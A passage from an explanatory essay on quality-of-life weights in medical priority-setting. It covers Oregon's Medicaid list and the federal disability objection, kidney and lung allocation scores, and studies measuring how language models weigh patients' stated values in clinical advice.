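Treatments with lower scores ranked higher. The gain was the patient's expected quality of life with treatment minus her expected quality without it. The commission in charge calculated each expected quality by multiplying the probability of every possible health state by the state's weight and adding the results. If treated patients have a 90% chance of full recovery, with a weight of 1, and a 10% chance of a state weighted 0.70, their expected quality is 0.97. If untreated patients die, the gain is also 0.97.

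The weights came from a modified Quality of Well-Being Scale, on which 0 is death and 1 is full functioning. Researchers telephoned about 1,000 Oregonians and asked them to rate symptoms and limitations, and they surveyed some disadvantaged groups separately. Panels of doctors and other providers estimated the probabilities.

People who read the draft found some of its rankings absurd. Hadorn published the figures behind the best-known examples in 1991:

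| Treatment | Gain in quality | Years | Cost | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splints for a jaw joint disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | 123.1 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 123.4 |

The splints therefore ranked just ahead of a life-saving operation, and tooth caps ranked just ahead of surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can be fatal.

Bad data could explain this. A gain of 0.16 is about a sixth of the distance from death to full health, which seems large for a sore jaw. If the true gain were 0.08, the splints' score would double to 246 and they would rank well below the appendectomy. Better surveys and cost records would fix this kind of error.

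Even if every figure in the table is right, one appendectomy costs as much as 58 sets of splints, which produce almost the same total benefit (58 × 0.16 × 5 = 46.4, against 0.97 × 48 = 46.6). Anyone who still thinks the appendectomy should come first disagrees with the rule itself, which lets many small benefits outweigh one life. Hadorn thought this was the main problem, and attributed the reaction to the "rule of rescue", the strong sense of duty people feel towards someone who will die without help. Someone committed to maximising total benefit could answer that the 58 people's pain matters too, and that we overlook them because none of them is in danger.

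Correcting the inputs and checking whether the ranking still looks wrong is a good way to separate the two kinds of error. Oregon's commission tried this only briefly before dropping the formula. It then sorted services into broad categories, ranked the categories and moved individual services by hand, so cost no longer directly set the order. Treatments that prevented death and led to full recovery ranked first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevented death without full recovery third.

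The new order partly followed what people had said at public meetings. Ian Timm, whose group ran the meetings, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Oregonians "valued quality of life more than length of life".

### The federal objection

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, and HHS refused on 3 August 1992. HHS objected that Oregon's Prioritized List rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less, and that this conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces the refusal letter and the accompanying legal analysis.

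HHS objected partly to the data, arguing that the telephone survey had turned stereotypes about disability into numbers. Oregon's own commission had noted that people who had experienced a health problem considered it less severe than people who had not experienced it did.

Oregon replied that the survey had a real but limited influence on the final list. HHS answered with the state's own analysis, which replaced all the survey's values with 0.5. More than 120 services moved by at least 30 places, more than 50 moved by at least 50, and one moved by 161. On a list of about 700, these moves show that the survey affected the order, but not how many patients would have lost or gained care, because coverage changes only when a service crosses the cutoff. The legislature had agreed to fund the first 587 services, so one that fell from 100 to 261 would still have been covered. HHS didn't report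 how many services crossed the cutoff, but thought Oregon probably couldn't prove that none would.

HHS also objected to the rule. The commissioners had moved services by hand, partly according to "quality of life" and "ability to function", and HHS held that this favoured people whom treatment could restore to independence. Better survey data would not have answered that objection, because even if disabled people had supplied every weight, the rule would have ranked a treatment that saved a life but left a disability below one that led to full recovery.

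A third complaint, which had little to do with quality-of-life scores, was that liver transplants for cirrhosis ranked 366th if alcohol had not caused the disease and 690th, below the cutoff, if it had. HHS could find no medical reason for the difference.

Some Oregonians suspected that the coming presidential election had influenced the refusal. The federal government approved a revised plan in March 1993, after Oregon removed the survey values from the ranking. Terdal, a health consumer advocate, sent the old letter to Oregon legislators in 2024 to support a bill that would ban QALYs from the same list.

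### Discounting years on dialysis

The American system for sharing out donated kidneys came close to using a quality-of-life weight a decade and a half after Oregon. OPTN/UNOS's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), from the network that runs organ allocation in the United States, proposed a measure called life years from transplant, or LYFT. It compares how long a candidate would live with a particular kidney and without one:

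LYFT = (years with a working transplant + 0.8 × years on dialysis if it fails) − (0.8 × years on dialysis without a transplant)

The 0.8 reflects the lower quality of life that dialysis patients report. The committee took it from two quality-of-life studies, published in 1996 and 1997, and wrote that the values in the literature agreed remarkably well. The weight compares dialysis with life after a transplant, whereas a utility on the usual scale compares it with full health. If life with a transplant has a utility of 0.75, a weight of 0.8 gives dialysis a utility of 0.60.

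In the proposal's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes would live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 on dialysis, a gain of 3.6 years before weighting for quality of life. If each year on dialysis is weighted at 0.8 and the transplant lasts for life, the weighted gain is 7.6 − (0.8 × 4.0) = 4.4.

The weight can also change who comes first. It adds more to the score of candidates who would live a long time on dialysis, because it discounts more of their years. Here are two invented candidates whose transplants would last for life:

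| Candidate | Years with transplant | Years on dialysis | LYFT with no discount | LYFT with the 0.8 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Bea | 8 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Ana comes first if a year on dialysis counts as 0.8 of a year, but Bea would come first if it counted as a full year. The order changes at 0.875. OPTN/UNOS would have estimated each candidate's survival from details such as age, diabetes and body mass index, but used the same 0.8 for everyone, whether they coped well with dialysis or could hardly bear it.

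LYFT was only one part of the proposed allocation score, which was a weighted sum:

score = LYFT × 0.8 × (1 − D) + years on dialysis so far × (0.8 × D + 0.2) + an allowance for candidates who are hard to match

D runs from 0 for the longest-lasting kidneys to 1 for the shortest-lasting. The 0.8s in this formula set the balance between benefit and waiting time and are not quality-of-life weights. When D is 0, each year of LYFT is worth 0.8 points and each year already spent on dialysis is worth 0.2. The quality-of-life discount raises Ana's LYFT by 1.6 years more than Bea's, or 1.28 points, so Bea would need 6.4 more years on dialysis to offset the difference. When D is 1, LYFT has no weight, so the discount makes no difference.

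Simulations suggested that the new system would add over 3,000 years of life in its first year, but the network never adopted LYFT. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, Freeman, Matas and colleagues gave the transplant surgeons' view that the measure raised many questions and that there was no clear agreement on its role. LYFT also favoured younger candidates, who have more years to gain, and critics saw this as unfair to older ones. The quality-of-life weight doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

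The policy that took effect in December 2014 kept a simpler estimate of survival after transplant, based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. The top 20% of candidates on that estimate get priority for the best 20% of kidneys. The estimate doesn't include life on dialysis or a discount for it. Researchers still calculate life years from transplant (LYFT), for example in *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* (Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues, 2025).

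### When the formula leaves quality out

A formula that ignores quality of life ranks options the same way as a QALY formula that gives every year the same positive utility, so it effectively assumes that all survival is equally good. If both of the patient's options have a utility of 1, dialysis gives 4 QALYs and the other option gives 2.5. If both have a utility of 0.3, the totals are 1.2 and 0.75, and dialysis still ranks higher.

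The lung allocation score, which the US network introduced in 2005, made that assumption. OPTN/UNOS describe its goals as fewer deaths on the waiting list and better survival in the first year after transplant. Its core was:

expected days alive in the year after a transplant − 2 × expected days alive in the next year without one

The designers doubled the second term to give urgent cases more weight, so they had considered how much one day should count relative to another. But the formula counted a day at home the same as a day on a ventilator. If a patient with emphysema was breathless at rest but likely to live out the year anyway, the formula did not count the benefit of being able to climb stairs again.

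A composite score replaced the US Lung Allocation Score in March 2023. The new score uses survival over five years after transplant instead of one, and adds points for candidates who are children, hard to match or close to the donor hospital. It has no term for recipients' quality of life.

There are good reasons to leave quality of life out of a score used to choose between people. A lung score that used utilities would face the objection HHS raised in Oregon, and the data behind survival estimates are easier to check. Counting a year of life equally for everyone is also a defensible view of fairness. These reasons don't apply when a patient is deciding about her own care, and a designer who uses a survival score to advise her has decided for her that quality doesn't matter.

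A model can acquire the same assumption in training. The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in 2018, learned from hospital records to recommend fluids and drugs for sepsis. It received a reward of 100 when a patient survived for 90 days and a penalty of 100 when the patient died. The reward for survival was the same whether the patient left hospital well or unable to recognise her family.

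### Telling a language model what the patient wants

A patient can tell a language model that she cares more about comfort than about time, but the model has no visible weight that shows how much her statement counted.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added one sentence from the patient to a case description and measured how far the recommendation moved. There were 12 such sentences, two opposing ones for each of six topics. In the quality-of-life pair, one patient values quality of life above length of life, and the other wants to live as long as possible whatever the side effects. A control version stated no preference.

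Four models gave a recommendation for each version and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu calculated a value sensitivity index for each statement:

sensitivity = size of the change from the control rating ÷ 4

Dividing by 4 turns the largest possible change, from 1 to 5, into a score of 1. Basu had also decided beforehand which way the rating should move for each of eight statements.

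| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change in points | Sensitivity | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

Every model reported in every case that it had acknowledged the patient's values, but this is weak evidence because the prompt included an instruction to take stated values into account. The two statements about quality and length of life moved the ratings by about 1.1 points on average, more than most of the other statements did.

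Basu calls the changes small, at 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the paper's formula gives 13% to 27%. Even those figures may understate how responsive the models are. A model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point, so it scores at most 0.25 when a patient asks for gentler care. Nobody knows how large the change should have been, because no doctors rated the same cases.

The bigger weakness is that Basu used only two of the 22 case descriptions extracted from 98,759 notes on Medicaid patients, one about a patient on chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort. Basu gave each version to each model once. The models also rated their own aggressiveness, and no clinician checked whether a 4 was more aggressive than a 3. Basu calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 cases and blinded clinicians.

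A second phase tested six changes to the prompt or procedure, using GPT-5.2 on only the heart case. Having the model score each treatment on several criteria and having it report its default leanings each raised the number of correct movements from 4 of 8 to 5 of 8, a difference that could easily be chance. Having it list the patient's values before answering slightly lowered its sensitivity. This is weak evidence that a model can write more about a patient's wishes without giving them more weight.

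### The priorities behind a model's choices

In their 2024 review, *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old boy who is rather short but has no clear hormone deficiency. They prompted GPT-4 to consider growth hormone from the viewpoint of his doctor, his insurer and his parents, to show how easily a user can steer it. They recommend that developers learn from utility elicitation.

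Steering a model towards one person's priorities proved harder. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Kohane had three models choose which of two patients a doctor should see first, for 200 pairs, and compared their choices with his own. After he showed them 100 of his other decisions as examples, agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.17 to 0.26 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.23 to 0.14 for Gemini Advanced and from 0.17 to 0.05 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results varied a lot between runs, the models are now old, and one doctor's choices are a narrow standard. In *The Human Values Project* (2025), Kohane called for an international effort to collect such decisions from many kinds of laypeople and professionals.

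For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, including Kohane (2026), wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model and had two doctors review each one. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options, which favour different principles from the four that METHAD's designers started with. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 US doctors answered once.

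The researchers then estimated the weights that best explain each model's choices. For each principle, they scored an option +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither, and took the difference between the two options' scores. They multiplied each difference by the principle's weight and added up the results. The logistic function from earlier sections converts this sum into the model's chance of choosing the first option.

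Suppose the dialysis patient refuses treatment. Overriding her promotes beneficence (+1) and violates autonomy (−1), while respecting her refusal is neutral on beneficence (0) and promotes autonomy (+1). Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. If a model weights beneficence at 0.8 and autonomy at 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the model would override her 45% of the time. If its weight on autonomy were 0.1, it would override her 65% of the time.

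Most models had priorities within the range of the doctors', but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro did not. When Chandak and colleagues converted the weights into shares, autonomy's share was 6.1% to 12.8% in these four models and 43.7% among the doctors as a group.

The models were also far more consistent than the doctors. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option, but a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. A patient who asks several doctors may hear different views, but if her hospital uses one model, she will probably get the same answer each time she asks.

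To see whether the content of the cases mattered, the researchers reworded the sentences about values or reversed their meaning. In the three models they tested, rewording changed fewer than 9% of decisions and reversal changed 23%, so the models responded to what the sentences meant. The other 77% of decisions stayed the same after the reversal, which isn't necessarily a fault, because the medical facts may have justified the same choice under both versions.

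These priorities are less certain than the percentages make them look. When other doctors marked the options again, the top principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, although mostly the same models remained furthest from the doctors. The 25 doctors were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, and OpenAI paid for part of the work. The method also can't show how a model weighs length of life against quality of life, because both count as beneficence. Two models with the same profile could therefore give the dialysis patient opposite advice.

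The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that Kohane and others have proposed labels disclosing the values built into clinical AI. Developers would test a system on standard scenarios and publish how it resolves them. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* warns that the scenarios would need regular replacement, since they may end up in later models' training data. A single figure per model would also mislead, because a model's ratings can differ between patients. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2 rated its default recommendation 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient.

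### Showing where the advice changes

A program that multiplies years by utility can easily report the break-even point, which for the dialysis patient is 0.5625. Few patients could judge a figure like that, so the program should present it as a choice between four years on dialysis and two years and three months in full health.

The other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose she would live between 3.5 and 4.5 years on dialysis, and her utility without it is between 0.85 and 0.95. The break-even point could then be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.68. Dialysis is the better choice if she rates it above that range, and declining is better if she rates it below. Her rating of 0.60 is inside the range, so the program should report that the inputs are too uncertain to support a recommendation. It could also run the other rules. If multiplication and the weighted sum give different results, more precise answers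 from the patient won't help until someone decides which rule suits her.

Oregon's test of replacing the survey's values with 0.5 did something similar for a whole list, although it became public during a dispute with HHS. Any agency that ranks treatments could publish such a test beforehand and, unlike HHS's letter, report which services cross the cutoff.

A language model has no formula to solve for a break-even point, but a doctor can change the patient's statement and run the case again. This is more reliable than asking the model how its advice would have differed, because its answer may not match the advice it would actually give. The doctor could try a series of statements, from "I'd accept anything for another year" to "I don't want to spend my time in clinics", and see where the recommendation changes. If it never changes, the patient should know that her preference made no difference.

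When the advice concerns only the patient, she should also be able to change the number and see the result at once. But when patients compete, candidates who could set their own weight would have a reason to describe dialysis as worse than they find it. Ana's LYFT, for example, would rise from 7 to 8 if the weight on her years of dialysis fell from 0.8 to 0.7. Candidates should still be able to see and dispute the weight, but someone with no stake in the ranking should decide whether to change it.
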